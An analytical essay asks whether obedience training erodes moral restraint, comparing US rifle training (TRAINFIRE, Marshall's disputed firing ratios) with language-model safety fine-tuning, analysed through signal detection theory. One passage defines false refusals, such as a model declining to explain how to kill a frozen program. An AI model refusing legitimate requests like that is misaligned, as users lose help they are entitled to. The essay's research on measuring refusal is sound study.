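# Does training for reflexive compliance erode moral restraint? Evidence from soldiers and AI models

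## What reflexive compliance and moral restraint are, and how to tell them apart

Training teaches both soldiers and AI models to do what people tell them. Armies drill soldiers to act on a command at once, because hesitation under fire gets people killed. AI developers train language models to answer requests without needless objections. Most orders and requests are legitimate, so this training usually does what its designers want. It is still unclear how it affects a soldier's or model's ability to refuse the few illegitimate ones.

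If a rifleman's unit comes under attack and the sergeant orders the squad to shoot back, the rifleman should shoot. If an officer orders the same rifleman to shoot unarmed villagers whom the squad is holding under guard, the rifleman should refuse. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Lieutenant William Calley testified at his murder trial that he had followed his captain's orders, but the US Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction in *United States v. Calley* (1973).

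*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives a parallel example for AI. Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if the user asks how to do it in order to kill their sister. The carving is the same in both cases, just as the rifleman's movements are, so an agent that attends only to the task will help with both requests.

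*Reflexive compliance* means carrying out an order or request without first judging whether it is right. *Moral restraint* means refraining from a wrongful act because it is wrong, while still carrying out legitimate orders and requests. A model that answers nothing does not show moral restraint, and neither does a soldier who holds fire only because the rifle has jammed. A *refusal* is an open decision not to do what someone has asked, and it shows moral restraint only if the request was wrongful. Refusing a legitimate request is a *false refusal*, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the model replies that it cannot help with killing.

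Soldiers can be punished for obeying an unlawful order or for disobeying a lawful one, according to the Orders Project's *Sourcebook* (2025), a guide for US service members who doubt an order. US military law leans towards obedience. The court in *United States v. Cherry* held that an order to perform a military duty is presumed lawful and that a subordinate disobeys it at his own peril. A writer in Lawfare explains that obeying orders is also a defence to a criminal charge, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Similarly, Ney (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, written as the Pentagon's top lawyer, describes a duty to refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of war. US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, as another writer in Lawfare points out, so it remains vague how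 clear the illegality must be. Soldiers in combat also do not always have time to deliberate, according to a contributor to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site.

One judge in the Calley case, writing separately, thought the "ordinary sense" test too strict for combat, partly because it allows serious punishment of people whose training inclines them to comply. This objection holds only if training can change how a soldier responds to a wrongful order, which has yet to be shown.

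### How a language model learns to comply and to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers seldom publish a model's full training process. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data and the intermediate versions of the models from every stage of training.

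The longest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. It absorbs facts about poisons along with a great deal of writing that condemns poisoners. After some similar further training, the model is a *base model*. It continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of obeying or refusing.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. For Olmo 3, it begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them (by checking a mathematical result, for example),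 and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers use the same tools to train models to refuse. They add harmful requests to the training examples and pair them with answers that decline. These pairs can be a small share of the examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments followed the Olmo 3 recipe, lists about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets among them, supplies 10,957, or roughly one in 190.

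The change in behaviour is still large. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of one small Olmo 3 model on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. That rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after preference tuning, and fell again to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Developers who want more compliance can use the same stages to reduce refusals, either by training on examples that answer requests an earlier version declined or by using rewards that penalise refusing.

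However, SORRY-Bench contains only harmful requests, so a model could score well on it by refusing nearly everything. The percentages therefore don't show whether fine-tuning taught the Olmo model to recognise harm or only to refuse more often.

### Three things compliance training could do

Suppose that each order seems more or less wrong to the agent, and that the agent refuses any order that seems wrong enough. The *threshold* is how wrong an order must seem before the agent refuses it. *Discrimination* is how well the agent's behaviour separates wrongful orders from legitimate ones. Compliance training could change either, or it could stop the agent's judgement from affecting its actions altogether.

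A higher threshold for refusal is the mildest of these effects. If an army punishes every refusal, or a developer rewards a model for answering every request, the agent has reason to refuse only the worst orders or requests. It can tell right from wrong as well as before and would still refuse to take part in a massacre, but it would now go along with many orders that are less obviously wrong. The Pentagon wants models that seldom refuse, which on its face means it wants a higher threshold.

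Weakened discrimination means becoming less able to tell wrongful orders from legitimate ones. This could happen if training leaves out the features that mark an order as wrongful. A soldier who has only fired at identical silhouettes has not practiced telling a gunman from a boy with a stick. A model that learns to comply as readily with harmful requests as with harmless ones may likewise stop distinguishing between them.

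The remaining possibility is a *bypass*, in which the agent can still judge the act wrong but that judgement has no effect on what it does. The word comes from the military debate. Kilner (2002), in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* in the US Army journal *Military Review*, contrasts reflexive action with reflective action. He writes that fire commands, battle drills and ranges with pop-up targets "create a bypass around the normal moral decision-making process". He credits them with raising the share of riflemen who fire. The army historian S.L.A. Marshall had put that share at under a quarter in the Second World War, though his figure is disputed.

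Kilner thinks such training is permissible and wants armies to keep it. He objects that they do not explain why killing in war can be justified, so soldiers work through the morality of it afterwards and some suffer lasting guilt, a form of what researchers now call moral injury. But his examples are mostly soldiers who shot enemy fighters, which he considers legitimate. They show that soldiers fired without making a decision, but not that the same soldiers would have fired on prisoners if ordered to. Two riflemen who return fire look identical even if only one of them has weighed the order, so an observer can tell them apart only by how they respond to a wrongful order.

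The three effects need different remedies. A commander or developer can lower a threshold again by changing the instructions or the incentives. Poor discrimination calls for practice on cases with known right answers. Neither remedy will do much about a bypass unless the soldier or model makes the judgement before acting.

### Measuring discrimination

Psychologists who study perception have long had to separate how well an observer detects a signal from how ready the observer is to report one. Their method, signal detection theory, carries over to refusals and needs just two rates. H is the share of wrongful orders that the agent refuses, and F is the share of legitimate orders that it refuses. Discrimination is then

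d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a distance along a bell curve, counted in standard deviations: z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1.

Apparent wrongness can be modelled as two bell curves of equal width, one for legitimate orders and one, higher on the scale, for wrongful orders. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The agent refuses every order that seems more wrong than its threshold. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the agent refuses both kinds of order equally often. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks can be calculated from the same two rates, as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A higher c means a greater reluctance to refuse.

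Suppose an agent refuses 90% of wrongful orders (H) and 20% of legitimate ones (F). Then z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is about 2.12. The agent's superiors think 20% is too high and train it until F is only 2%, which makes z(F) −2.05. If d′ is still 2.12, z(H) must now be 0.07, so H is about 53%. The agent can tell wrongful orders from legitimate ones as well as before, but it now carries out 47% of wrongful orders instead of 10%. If H has instead dropped to 10%, d′ is −1.28 + 2.05, or about 0.77, and the agent has also become worse at telling the two apart.

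| | H | F | d′ | c | Wrongful orders carried out, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 10 |
| Threshold raised, discrimination intact | 53% | 2% | 2.12 | 0.99 | 47 |
| Threshold raised, discrimination reduced | 10% | 2% | 0.77 | 1.67 | 90 |

d′ also determines how often a randomly drawn wrongful order seems worse to the agent than a randomly drawn legitimate one. This happens 93% of the time when d′ is 2.12 and 71% of the time when it is 0.77. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) calculated d′ for the refusals of 13 language models. Nvidia's small Nemotron-3-Nano-4B scored 2.11, almost the same as the example's starting value of 2.12. The lowest score was 0.98.

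A raised threshold can easily be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose that only 10 of every 10,000 orders are wrongful. Moving from the first row of the table to the second cuts false refusals from about 2,000 to about 200 but raises the number of wrongful orders carried out from one to nearly five. Total errors still fall by about 90%.

There is decent evidence that the threshold can move without discrimination changing. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives ahead of the user's request. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on d′ were smaller and differed in direction from model to model. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested training instead of prompts, using questions such as whether a humidifier would help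 a very dry room. They altered the internal activity of four models to make them approve actions more readily, then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. This moved the threshold without significantly changing discrimination. Training on the correct answers raised discrimination and increased accuracy on new questions of the same type by 17 to 24 percentage points. None of the questions tested whether a model would refuse to do harm, so the experiment shows that training can move the threshold alone, but not whether training for compliance does.

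d′ also has weaknesses. It assumes bell curves of equal width, so if wrongful orders vary more than legitimate ones in how bad they look, a shift in the threshold alone will change d′. It is also unstable in small samples. Because z of 100% is infinite, researchers add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total, so a model that refuses eight out of eight wrongful requests gets an H of 94%. If it had refused seven, d′ would be about 0.6 lower. This matters for the three leading commercial models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, because each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

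Studies also disagree about what a refusal is. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question as a non-refusal. The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) followed a rule that any response that fails to provide the requested information is a refusal. A response that only asks what a knife is for would therefore be a refusal in the second study but not in the first.

### Finding a bypass

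An agent that carries out every order by reflex, apart from rare random lapses, refuses wrongful and legitimate orders at the same very low rate, so its d′ is zero. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of order apart also has a d′ of zero, so d′ alone cannot distinguish these agents. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their analysis describes refusal behaviour and does not directly measure whether a model recognises a harmful request.

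A researcher can tell the two agents apart by also measuring how they judge the same acts. After recording what an agent does with each order, the researcher describes the order and asks whether carrying it out would be wrong. The answers give a second H, F and d′. If d′ is 2.12 for the answers but 0.77 for the actions, the agent can still tell which orders are wrong, but that knowledge isn't controlling what it does. If d′ is 0.77 for both, its judgement has weakened too.

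A raised threshold can also produce a gap between verdict and action, since the agent obeys orders it considers somewhat wrong. Grading orders by severity helps distinguish a raised threshold from a complete bypass. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used 300 basic requests at five levels of harm and compared models' predictions of their own refusals with what they then did. A model with a raised threshold should still refuse the most harmful requests, whereas a model with a complete bypass should refuse at about the same rate at every level. A model might correctly predict that it will comply with a request it would call wrong, however, so its predictions can't be treated as its verdicts.

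With a model, researchers can also examine internal activity, for instance by training a simple classifier to detect from it whether a request is harmful. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their fully trained versions and concludes that the later training changes how models read out what they represent. A model's answers alone may therefore be a poor guide to what it represents. But a successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model treats it as a reason to refuse.

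The evidence from soldiers is mostly testimony, most of it given long after the events. Kilner quotes a veteran of the fighting in Somalia who had "absolutely no ethical or moral problems" with pulling the trigger that day but years later found it hard to live with having killed. This could be a bypass, in which he judged the act morally only afterwards, or a change of mind, in which he thought the shooting right at the time and came to see it differently at home.

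## How armies trained soldiers to fire without hesitating

The pop-up ranges that Kilner describes date from the 1950s, when the US Army redesigned its basic rifle course. Marshall had helped build support for the redesign with *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which he argued that most American riflemen in the Second World War had not fired at the enemy even when they could, and that better training would change this.

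### What Marshall recommended

Marshall thought the average soldier had absorbed a civilian's horror of killing so deeply that it could stop him from firing without his knowing why. He wanted instructors to teach men to fire at places where an enemy might be, such as a treeline or a riverbank, instead of waiting for a visible enemy. This suited battlefields where everyone hides. He also expected a rifleman to feel less resistance to shooting at a house or a tree than at a person.

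Marshall found that machine-gun crews almost always fired, and that riflemen fired far more if a nearby leader demanded it, according to a summary in *Killology Research Group* (2005), a blog post. He therefore also proposed that junior leaders move along the line directing the shooting, and that soldiers keep talking to one another so that nobody felt alone.

In a history thesis, McKinnie (2016) credits Marshall with convincing the US government and military that they needed better combat psychology. It is less clear that they needed more rifle fire. In *Volume of Fire as an Effective Measurement of Infantry Performance In Battle*, Crenshaw (1986), then an Army major, reviewed battles from the Second World War to Vietnam and concluded that machine guns, mortars, artillery and the initiative of individual soldiers had mattered more than how much the riflemen fired.

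### TRAINFIRE

The Human Resources Research Office, an Army contractor at George Washington University, developed the new rifle course. In June 1953 Howard Sarvis, a civilian from Idaho, sent President Eisenhower his ideas on rifle shooting. The Army passed the letter to the researchers, who met Sarvis that October and began work on TRAINFIRE in 1954. *TRAINFIRE I* (McFann, Hammes and Taylor, 1955) describes the resulting course.

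They listed *Men Against Fire* and two of Marshall's reports from Korea in their bibliography, and agreed that soldiers often failed to fire. But they wanted accuracy more than volume, and complained that troops in Korea had come to rely on heavy fire instead of aimed fire. They cited an estimate that soldiers there had detected fewer than a third of the targets they could have recognised. On this view, many riflemen held their fire because they saw nothing to shoot at.

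The existing course did little about that. Trainees spent 30 hours on preparation before firing a shot, then fired at bull's-eyes at known distances. A critic quoted by McFann and colleagues complained that such targets don't move and are easier to see than anything in the field. Towards the end, the course included some man-shaped targets, but they stood in clear view. In one exercise, some targets were marked as friendly. McFann and colleagues objected that these introduced "a hesitancy factor of questionable value", and their outline of the new course mentions no friendly targets.

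Trainees on the new course began shooting in the fifth hour. Instructors fired the rifle from the thigh, the belly and the chin to show trainees that it would not hurt them. Trainees still learned the basics on half-bull's-eyes, about 25 metres away. They then practised finding camouflaged targets, using nearby landmarks to fix their positions, and estimating their range. After that they fired at pop-up silhouettes, slowly at first and later under time limits, with targets appearing briefly and in no predictable order. Further exercises added targets that moved sideways and surprise targets that appeared as the trainee advanced.

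The stationary target, nicknamed "Punchy Pete", was a cardboard silhouette that an electric mechanism swung upright from a hole in the ground. When a bullet hit, it jarred a switch clamped to the cardboard, and the silhouette fell. McFann, Taylor and colleagues (1955) call this a "killable" target in their memo on the devices, *Realistic Targets for the Training and Testing of Combat Riflemen*, and say its main advantage was immediate knowledge of accuracy. The moving target ran along a track on a hand-cranked carriage and did not fall when hit.

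### The 1954 trial

In the autumn of 1954, the researchers tested the course on 112 recruits at Fort Benning, Georgia, and gave the conventional course to another 108 there. Both groups had mostly inexperienced instructors. A third group of 50 took the conventional course at Fort Jackson, South Carolina, under the regular staff. The new course took 74 hours and 343 rounds of ammunition, 16 hours and 34 rounds less than the conventional one.

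All three groups then took the same two tests. In the shooting test, a trainee could fire one round at each of 56 camouflaged silhouettes, which appeared for a few seconds apiece. In the detection test, a soldier hid in front of the trainees 14 times. Each time he lay still at first, then made himself easier to spot by moving slowly, then by moving quickly or showing a shiny helmet liner, and finally by firing a blank.

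| Average per trainee | New course | Conventional, Fort Benning | Conventional, Fort Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets hit, of 56 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 19.0 |
| Rounds that missed | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| Moving targets hit, of 12 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Hidden soldiers detected, of 14, while still | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Detected by the end of slow movement | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Detected by the end of fast movement | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

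Trainees on the new course spotted over a quarter more of the hidden soldiers before the blank shot than the conventional group at the same fort did, but they hit only 8% more targets. The difference in hits on moving targets was not statistically significant. The researchers later learned that the Fort Jackson group had missed 16 hours of field firing, which makes it a poor comparison. The shooting test also used the same kind of pop-up target as the new course, so familiarity may explain some of the advantage.

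*Extension of Research in TRAINFIRE I Basic Rifle Marksmanship Course* (McFann, Buchanan and colleagues, 1958) reported a follow-up trial of a revised course, whose trainees again detected and hit more targets than the conventional group. More of them also qualified on the old known-distance range, although a larger share of the conventional group reached the top grade there. The Army adopted the approach in the late 1950s.

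The most telling figure on hesitation is the number of rounds each trainee fired, which the researchers did not dwell on. Adding hits and misses gives about 45 rounds in every group, so trainees on both courses fired at about 80% of the targets. The new course increased hits without increasing the number of shots. A recruit who doesn't fire at a cardboard target has probably failed to see it, so this figure is weak evidence about willingness to shoot a person. The trial did not measure that willingness, and the researchers had excluded conscientious objectors, the recruits most likely to lack it.

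In a small exercise that came closer to what Marshall had wanted, ten squads from the new course advanced across open ground and fired at hidden positions they could locate only by smoke, flashes, dust and noise. About one round in five hit a target. Experienced observers thought the squads were better prepared for such targets than many squads they had seen in combat, but the exercise included no conventionally trained squads for comparison.

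### Quick Fire, battle drills and fire commands

During the Vietnam War the Army added Quick Fire, a technique for enemies who appear suddenly at close range. The soldier points the rifle at the target and shoots without using the sights. Of everything the Army taught in rifle training, this looks the most like a reflex.

Quick Fire was also of limited use, because skipping the deliberate step of aiming helped soldiers hit someone first only at very short range. *An Experimental Review of Basic Combat Rifle Marksmanship* (Dees, Magner and McCluskey, 1971) reports 21 experiments on what the Army should teach riflemen. With the standard sight, Quick Fire beat aimed fire only at about 10 metres or less, and it was generally worse from about 25 metres. At 50 and 75 metres, soldiers who aimed scored their first hit sooner than those who did not. With a larger rear sight, aimed fire was at least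 as good as Quick Fire at every distance up to 50 metres. Dees and colleagues suggested that soldiers should aim more carefully at more distant targets, and wrote that the value of Quick Fire's training methods had not yet been demonstrated.

The other two practices Kilner names apply to groups. A *battle drill* is a rehearsed sequence that a unit begins on a simple cue, without waiting for a plan. When a squad comes under fire, for example, its members take cover, shoot back and report where the enemy is. A *fire command* is a leader's order giving the direction, target, range and kind of fire, followed by the word to begin. A veteran writing in American Heritage's *US Infantrymen Under Fire* argues that Marshall wrongly assumed riflemen choose when to shoot. In principle, the veteran says, a rifleman is "part of a shooting machine" that officers and sergeants control.

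On a pop-up range, the trainee fires when he sees a target, but under a fire command he fires when a superior who has already decided to shoot gives the order. Writers on the subject often treat the two as a single kind of conditioning, though only firing on command is compliance with an order.

### Grossman's conditioning account

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, gave the best-known version of that view in *On Killing* (1995). He argues that nearly everyone has a resistance to killing another person, so strong that many soldiers in earlier wars would rather have died than overcome it. Modern training, he says, overcomes it through *operant conditioning*, in which rewards and punishments change how often a person or animal does something.

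Grossman describes training on the pop-up range as operant conditioning. The man-shaped silhouette is the stimulus and the quick shot is the response. The reward is the target's fall, and later the badge, praise or leave that a good score earns. After enough repetitions the soldier shoots automatically, even when frightened, much as children who have practised fire drills file out of a burning school. Grossman adds that hearing and talking about killing throughout training desensitises soldiers. His main evidence that this training works is a rise in firing rates between the Second World War and Vietnam, which historians dispute.

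The designers of TRAINFIRE listed the learning principles behind their course, including repetition, motivation and prompt knowledge of results, but they wrote nothing about a resistance to killing. They set out to reduce trainees' fear of the rifle, and they made the target fall so that the trainee would know whether he had aimed well.

This doesn't refute Grossman, because a reward can shape behaviour whether or not anyone intended it to. A falling target could teach accuracy and readiness to kill at the same time. But the 1954 trial isn't evidence that it did, because the researchers tested the course as a whole and could not say how much the falling targets contributed even to marksmanship.

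Conditioning can also teach a person when *not* to respond, if shooting the wrong target brings a penalty. The friendly targets on the old course could have served that purpose. Duke Today (2015) describes a more recent simulation in which people who had practised inhibiting their responses shot fewer civilians and more of the right targets. A pop-up range's effect on restraint therefore depends partly on which targets the instructors include.

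Whether this training erodes moral restraint also depends on why soldiers resist killing. Grossman regards the resistance as innate, close to a phobia. Critics point out that chimpanzees kill members of rival bands, and suggest that human reluctance to kill comes mostly from upbringing and ethical belief. If Grossman is right, a soldier could lose the phobia and still be able to judge whom it is wrong to shoot. The more worrying possibility is that the critics are right about where the reluctance comes from and Grossman is right that conditioning overrides it, because the training would then override something much closer to moral restraint.

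### Does the training prevent reflection?

In *Military Training and Revisionist Just War Theory's Practicability Problem*, Surber (2023) goes further than Grossman and argues that such training works by keeping soldiers from reflecting on the morality of killing. Philosophers such as Jeff McMahan hold that soldiers have no right to kill if their country lacks a just cause for war, and that they should refuse to fight. Surber uses her claim about training to argue that real soldiers cannot meet this standard.

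Surber argues that because people resist killing, states can wage war only by training soldiers to overcome that resistance. US training does this by having recruits repeat the shot until a glimpse of a human shape triggers it, cutting them off from civilian life, replacing "killing" with phrases such as "engaging a target", and building loyalty to the group. These methods aim to stop soldiers from asking whether the killing is unjust, and a soldier who never asks cannot recognise a duty to refuse. In Surber's view, the training cannot excuse particular soldiers, because it is what makes someone a professional soldier in the first place. A moral theory that requires soldiers to ask whether a killing is unjust therefore requires something that they, by definition, cannot do.

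Surber's argument is weak where it infers what soldiers can do from what the training aims to do. Surber's main evidence that the training works is the same disputed rise in firing rates. Even if the figures are right, they show only that more soldiers fired, not that those soldiers had stopped reflecting.

Surber's article also contains a counterexample. She cites the observation that many American soldiers in Vietnam realised their war was unjust only once they got there, so they reflected despite their training. Kilner similarly expects soldiers who kill by reflex to reconsider it one day. The reflection that training suppresses in the seconds before a shot may return that evening, in time to affect what the soldier does the next morning.

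Her comparison with surgeons supports the same conclusion. Surgeons have to lose their revulsion at cutting people open, and training helps them do so, but they can still judge that a patient does not need an operation.

Surber concedes that the conditioning takes hold to different degrees in different people, that soldiers also study the law of war, and that they have a legal duty to disobey illegal orders. She suspects that armies give this legal training less weight than drill, and cites Australia's defence academy, where recruits had 205 hours of drill and ceremonial training over three years but 24 hours of military law. Those hours reflect the academy's priorities but don't measure how the training affected anyone's judgement. Surber gives no verdict on whether conditioning can reduce a person's capacity for moral agency, and defers to neuroscience and neuropsychology.

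Despite these objections, a well-drilled soldier in a sudden firefight may still shoot before any moral thought occurs to him. It is less clear how far this carries over to a wrongful order. McFann and colleagues designed TRAINFIRE on the principle that a skill transfers best when the later situation resembles the training. By that principle, practice on pop-up silhouettes should matter most when an armed stranger suddenly appears. An order to shoot prisoners closely resembles the training only in that a superior gives the command. The prisoners are in plain view and pose no threat that calls for haste. If anything in these reforms makes soldiers readier to carry out such an order, practice in obeying fire commands is a likelier cause than the targets, but neither the TRAINFIRE trials nor the Quick Fire experiments tested how that practice affects refusal.

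## What the firing-rate figures show

Grossman and Surber both rely on the claim that American soldiers became much more likely to fire between the Second World War and Vietnam. The figures come from Marshall, who put the firing rate at 15 to 25% in the Second World War, more than half in Korea and close to 100% in Vietnam. Historians have given good reasons to doubt these figures, and the evidence that training caused the rise is weaker still. If they are right and training did cause the rise, the Army found a way to change what most soldiers do in battle, and it is natural to worry about what else the training changed.

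### What Marshall counted

*Men Against Fire* contains two versions of the wartime figure, and Fredric Smoler quotes both in American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (1989). In the first, 75% of men "will not fire or will not persist in firing" at the enemy, so a man who shoots twice and then stops counts as a non-firer. In the second, no more than 15% of men on average had fired at all during an entire engagement, whether with rifles, grenades, bazookas or machine guns, and the best companies reached 25%. The first version implies that 25% of men kept firing, which is more than the 15% who fired at all in the second. The two are consistent only if the first version's 25% describes the best units.

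Any such percentage also depends on which soldiers are included in the total. Harold Leinbaugh, who commanded an American rifle company in Germany and came to despise Marshall's theory, pointed out that a standard assault keeps a reserve at every level from the division down to the company, so most of a division has nobody to shoot at on a given day.

Marshall was more careful about Korea. His *Commentary On Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea* (1951), written for an Army research office, covers about 50 actions from the winter of 1950–51. He wrote that the increase in firing since the Second World War "can be felt, rather than accurately counted". He estimated that well over 50% of the troops in a position to exchange fire with the enemy used "one weapon or another" during an engagement. A soldier who only threw a grenade would count, and Marshall noted that novices often started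 with one.

Two pages later, Marshall estimated the figures for an average company in more detail. Between 12 and 20% of the men fired and showed some initiative, and another 25 to 35% took some part in the firing. The total of 37 to 55% is lower than "well over 50%", perhaps because a company includes men who had no view of the enemy. The 55% that writers usually quote for Korea is the sum of the two upper limits. Marshall warned of a considerable margin of error, and elsewhere in the report he wrote that usually half of a squad or less did the active fighting.

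In a 2002 article on HistoryNet, Russell Glenn reports Marshall's conclusion that in Vietnam it was "not unusual" for close to 100% of infantrymen to engage the enemy in a firefight. This means that very high rates were common, but it doesn't give an average.

### The missing data

Marshall said the Second World War figures came from group interviews. He would gather the survivors of a company after a fight and question them together until he could reconstruct what had happened. Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, searched for the data and published the results in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988).

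According to American Heritage, Spiller found that Marshall gave the number of companies as about 400 in *Men Against Fire*, 603 in lectures and "something over 500" in 1957. By Marshall's own account, each company took two to four days. A hostile 2007 HistoryNet article points out that he began only after the landing on Makin Island, in the Pacific, in November 1943. Japan surrendered 21 months later. At three days each, he could have covered about 210 companies in that time, even with no days off and no travel.

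Spiller also found no sign that Marshall had asked soldiers in a smaller number of companies whether they had fired. The surviving field notebooks contain no tallies, and Marshall never mentioned collecting statistics in his letters. Marshall's assistant John Westover, who was usually present at the European interviews, did not remember him asking this. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

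The record of Makin, where Marshall first tried the method, suggests instead that soldiers fired too readily. The Army's history of the battle, based on his manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men. At one point an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and soldiers shot at the trees and bushes even after he admitted that he had seen nobody. According to Engen's *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (2011), Marshall admitted in his memoirs that he left the wild shooting out of his reports because he already thought too little fire was the more serious problem.

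In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) reports interviewing Frank Brennan, a lieutenant in Korea who escorted Marshall to the front two or three times in the spring of 1953. Marshall would sit in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men for an hour or two and ask what they had seen and done, taking occasional notes. Brennan thought this worked well for reconstructing a fight, but firing came up only incidentally, and Marshall did not ask every man about it. Brennan also remembered asking Marshall whether the percentages in *Men Against Fire* were supportable. He first told Chambers that Marshall had assured him they were, then said he wasn't sure he had got a definite answer.

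Chambers concludes that Marshall wanted a dramatic statistic and that the one-quarter figure "was probably a guess". Brennan's testimony supports this only indirectly, because he was speaking nearly 48 years later about a trip Marshall made as a newspaper correspondent, after publishing both the wartime and the Korean figures. The 1951 report describes a more thorough procedure, in which the whole company met, officers included, and those who had used a weapon raised their hands. The case against the wartime figure rests mainly on Spiller's search, which shows that nobody can check the figure. Even if Marshall was guessing, he had talked to a great many soldiers and could still have been roughly right.

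### The defence of Marshall

Westover defended Marshall on those grounds. In a statement quoted in History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall*, he called the claim of 400 or 600 interviews "an obvious exaggeration". He thought Marshall had conducted perhaps a hundred in the Second World War and had read scores more by other Army historians. Westover wrote that Marshall was an "intuitive thinker" who did not run surveys, but that his generalisations "contained the essence of truth".

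Westover also insisted in a letter to American Heritage that he and Marshall had discussed the ratio of men who fired. That contradicts Spiller, who reported that Westover recalled no such conversations. Westover's letter leaves responsibility for the statistics with Marshall. Westover himself believed that "a large percentage of American soldiers are not aggressive", a view he had formed partly by watching inexperienced divisions in North Africa and Italy. A reader could accept that view and still reject the 15% figure.

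Some independent evidence supports Marshall's theory. His grandson, a newspaper columnist, said that reports by other combat historians in the Marshall archive at El Paso confirmed it. Engen found a few wartime complaints about soldiers not firing, almost all in US Army reports, although some of the same reports criticise excessive shooting. General James Gavin of the 82nd Airborne Division, by contrast, said that all of his infantry had fired, but a general is poorly placed to know that and has reasons to say it. Some American riflemen probably did hold their fire when they should have shot, but none of this evidence can establish how many.

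### What Canadian officers reported

Engen found a better set of records in Ottawa. The British army had designed a long questionnaire about battle experience, which Canadian captains, majors and lieutenant-colonels completed as they left the front line in 1944 and 1945 (History News Network, *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*). In *Canadians Against Fire*, Engen (2008) concluded from these forms that Marshall's ratio does not apply to the Canadian army, whatever its merits elsewhere.

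Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), a review of Engen's later book, quotes the main finding that in 161 forms, no officer complained that his men fired too little or that many took no part. The officers worried more about too much fire. New soldiers shot at shadows and noises, which gave away their position, and they sometimes hit civilians or their own side because they had not checked who was there.

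Other wartime research is consistent with this. British and Canadian technical teams studied weapon use in more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945, questioning both privates and officers. Engen found no sign that the teams had encountered widespread non-firing. He also cites a large survey of American soldiers by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, in which replacements were much more likely to shoot before they could see a target than to freeze.

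None of these studies counted who fired. The volume of fire is also a poor guide to the firing rate, since two machine-gunners and a few nervous recruits can produce heavy fire while everyone else does nothing. Still, an officer whose riflemen mostly did not fire had good reason to mention it on an internal form about tactics and weapons. It is hard to believe that all 161 officers failed to notice or kept quiet.

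Engen raises another objection that would apply even if Marshall's figure were accurate. Marshall seldom spent more than a few days with a company, so at best he learned who had fired in one action. Suppose that a fifth of the men fire in each action. If a different, random fifth fires each time, about 89% of the men will have fired at least once after ten actions (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the same men fire each time, the share stays at 20%. Only the second pattern would suggest that most soldiers cannot bring themselves to kill, and Marshall could not tell which pattern he was seeing.

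### Who didn't fire in Vietnam, and why

In 1987 Glenn surveyed 258 veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division who had served in Vietnam. Nine of them, or 3.5%, said they had never fired on the enemy. That figure covers a whole tour of duty, while Marshall's 15 to 25% covers a single engagement, so comparing the two is a mistake. Glenn also asked the veterans what share of their fellow soldiers fired in a given engagement, because he suspected that some men would not admit their own failures. Their estimates, which are a better comparison with Marshall's figure, averaged about 84% for men with individual weapons, such as rifles and grenade launchers, and about 90% for men on crew-served weapons, mostly machine guns.

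The veterans made these estimates from memory at least 15 years after the event, and each could have seen only part of any firefight. Their explanations of why the other 16% did not fire are more informative than the percentage.

Many of those men had other duties. A platoon leader, medic or radio operator who stopped to shoot was neglecting his job, and an assistant machine-gunner's first duty was to load the gun. Others risked hitting their own men if they fired, because they were at the back of a column in thick jungle or across the base from a night attack. Rifles also jammed, and many soldiers who had trained on the M-14 received the unfamiliar M-16 when they arrived.

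Sometimes holding fire was the right tactic. Patrols collecting intelligence let the enemy walk past, and so did ambush parties that were badly outnumbered. At night, experienced units preferred grenades and mines because a machine gun's flash would reveal its position. Some units were in areas where their orders forbade firing.

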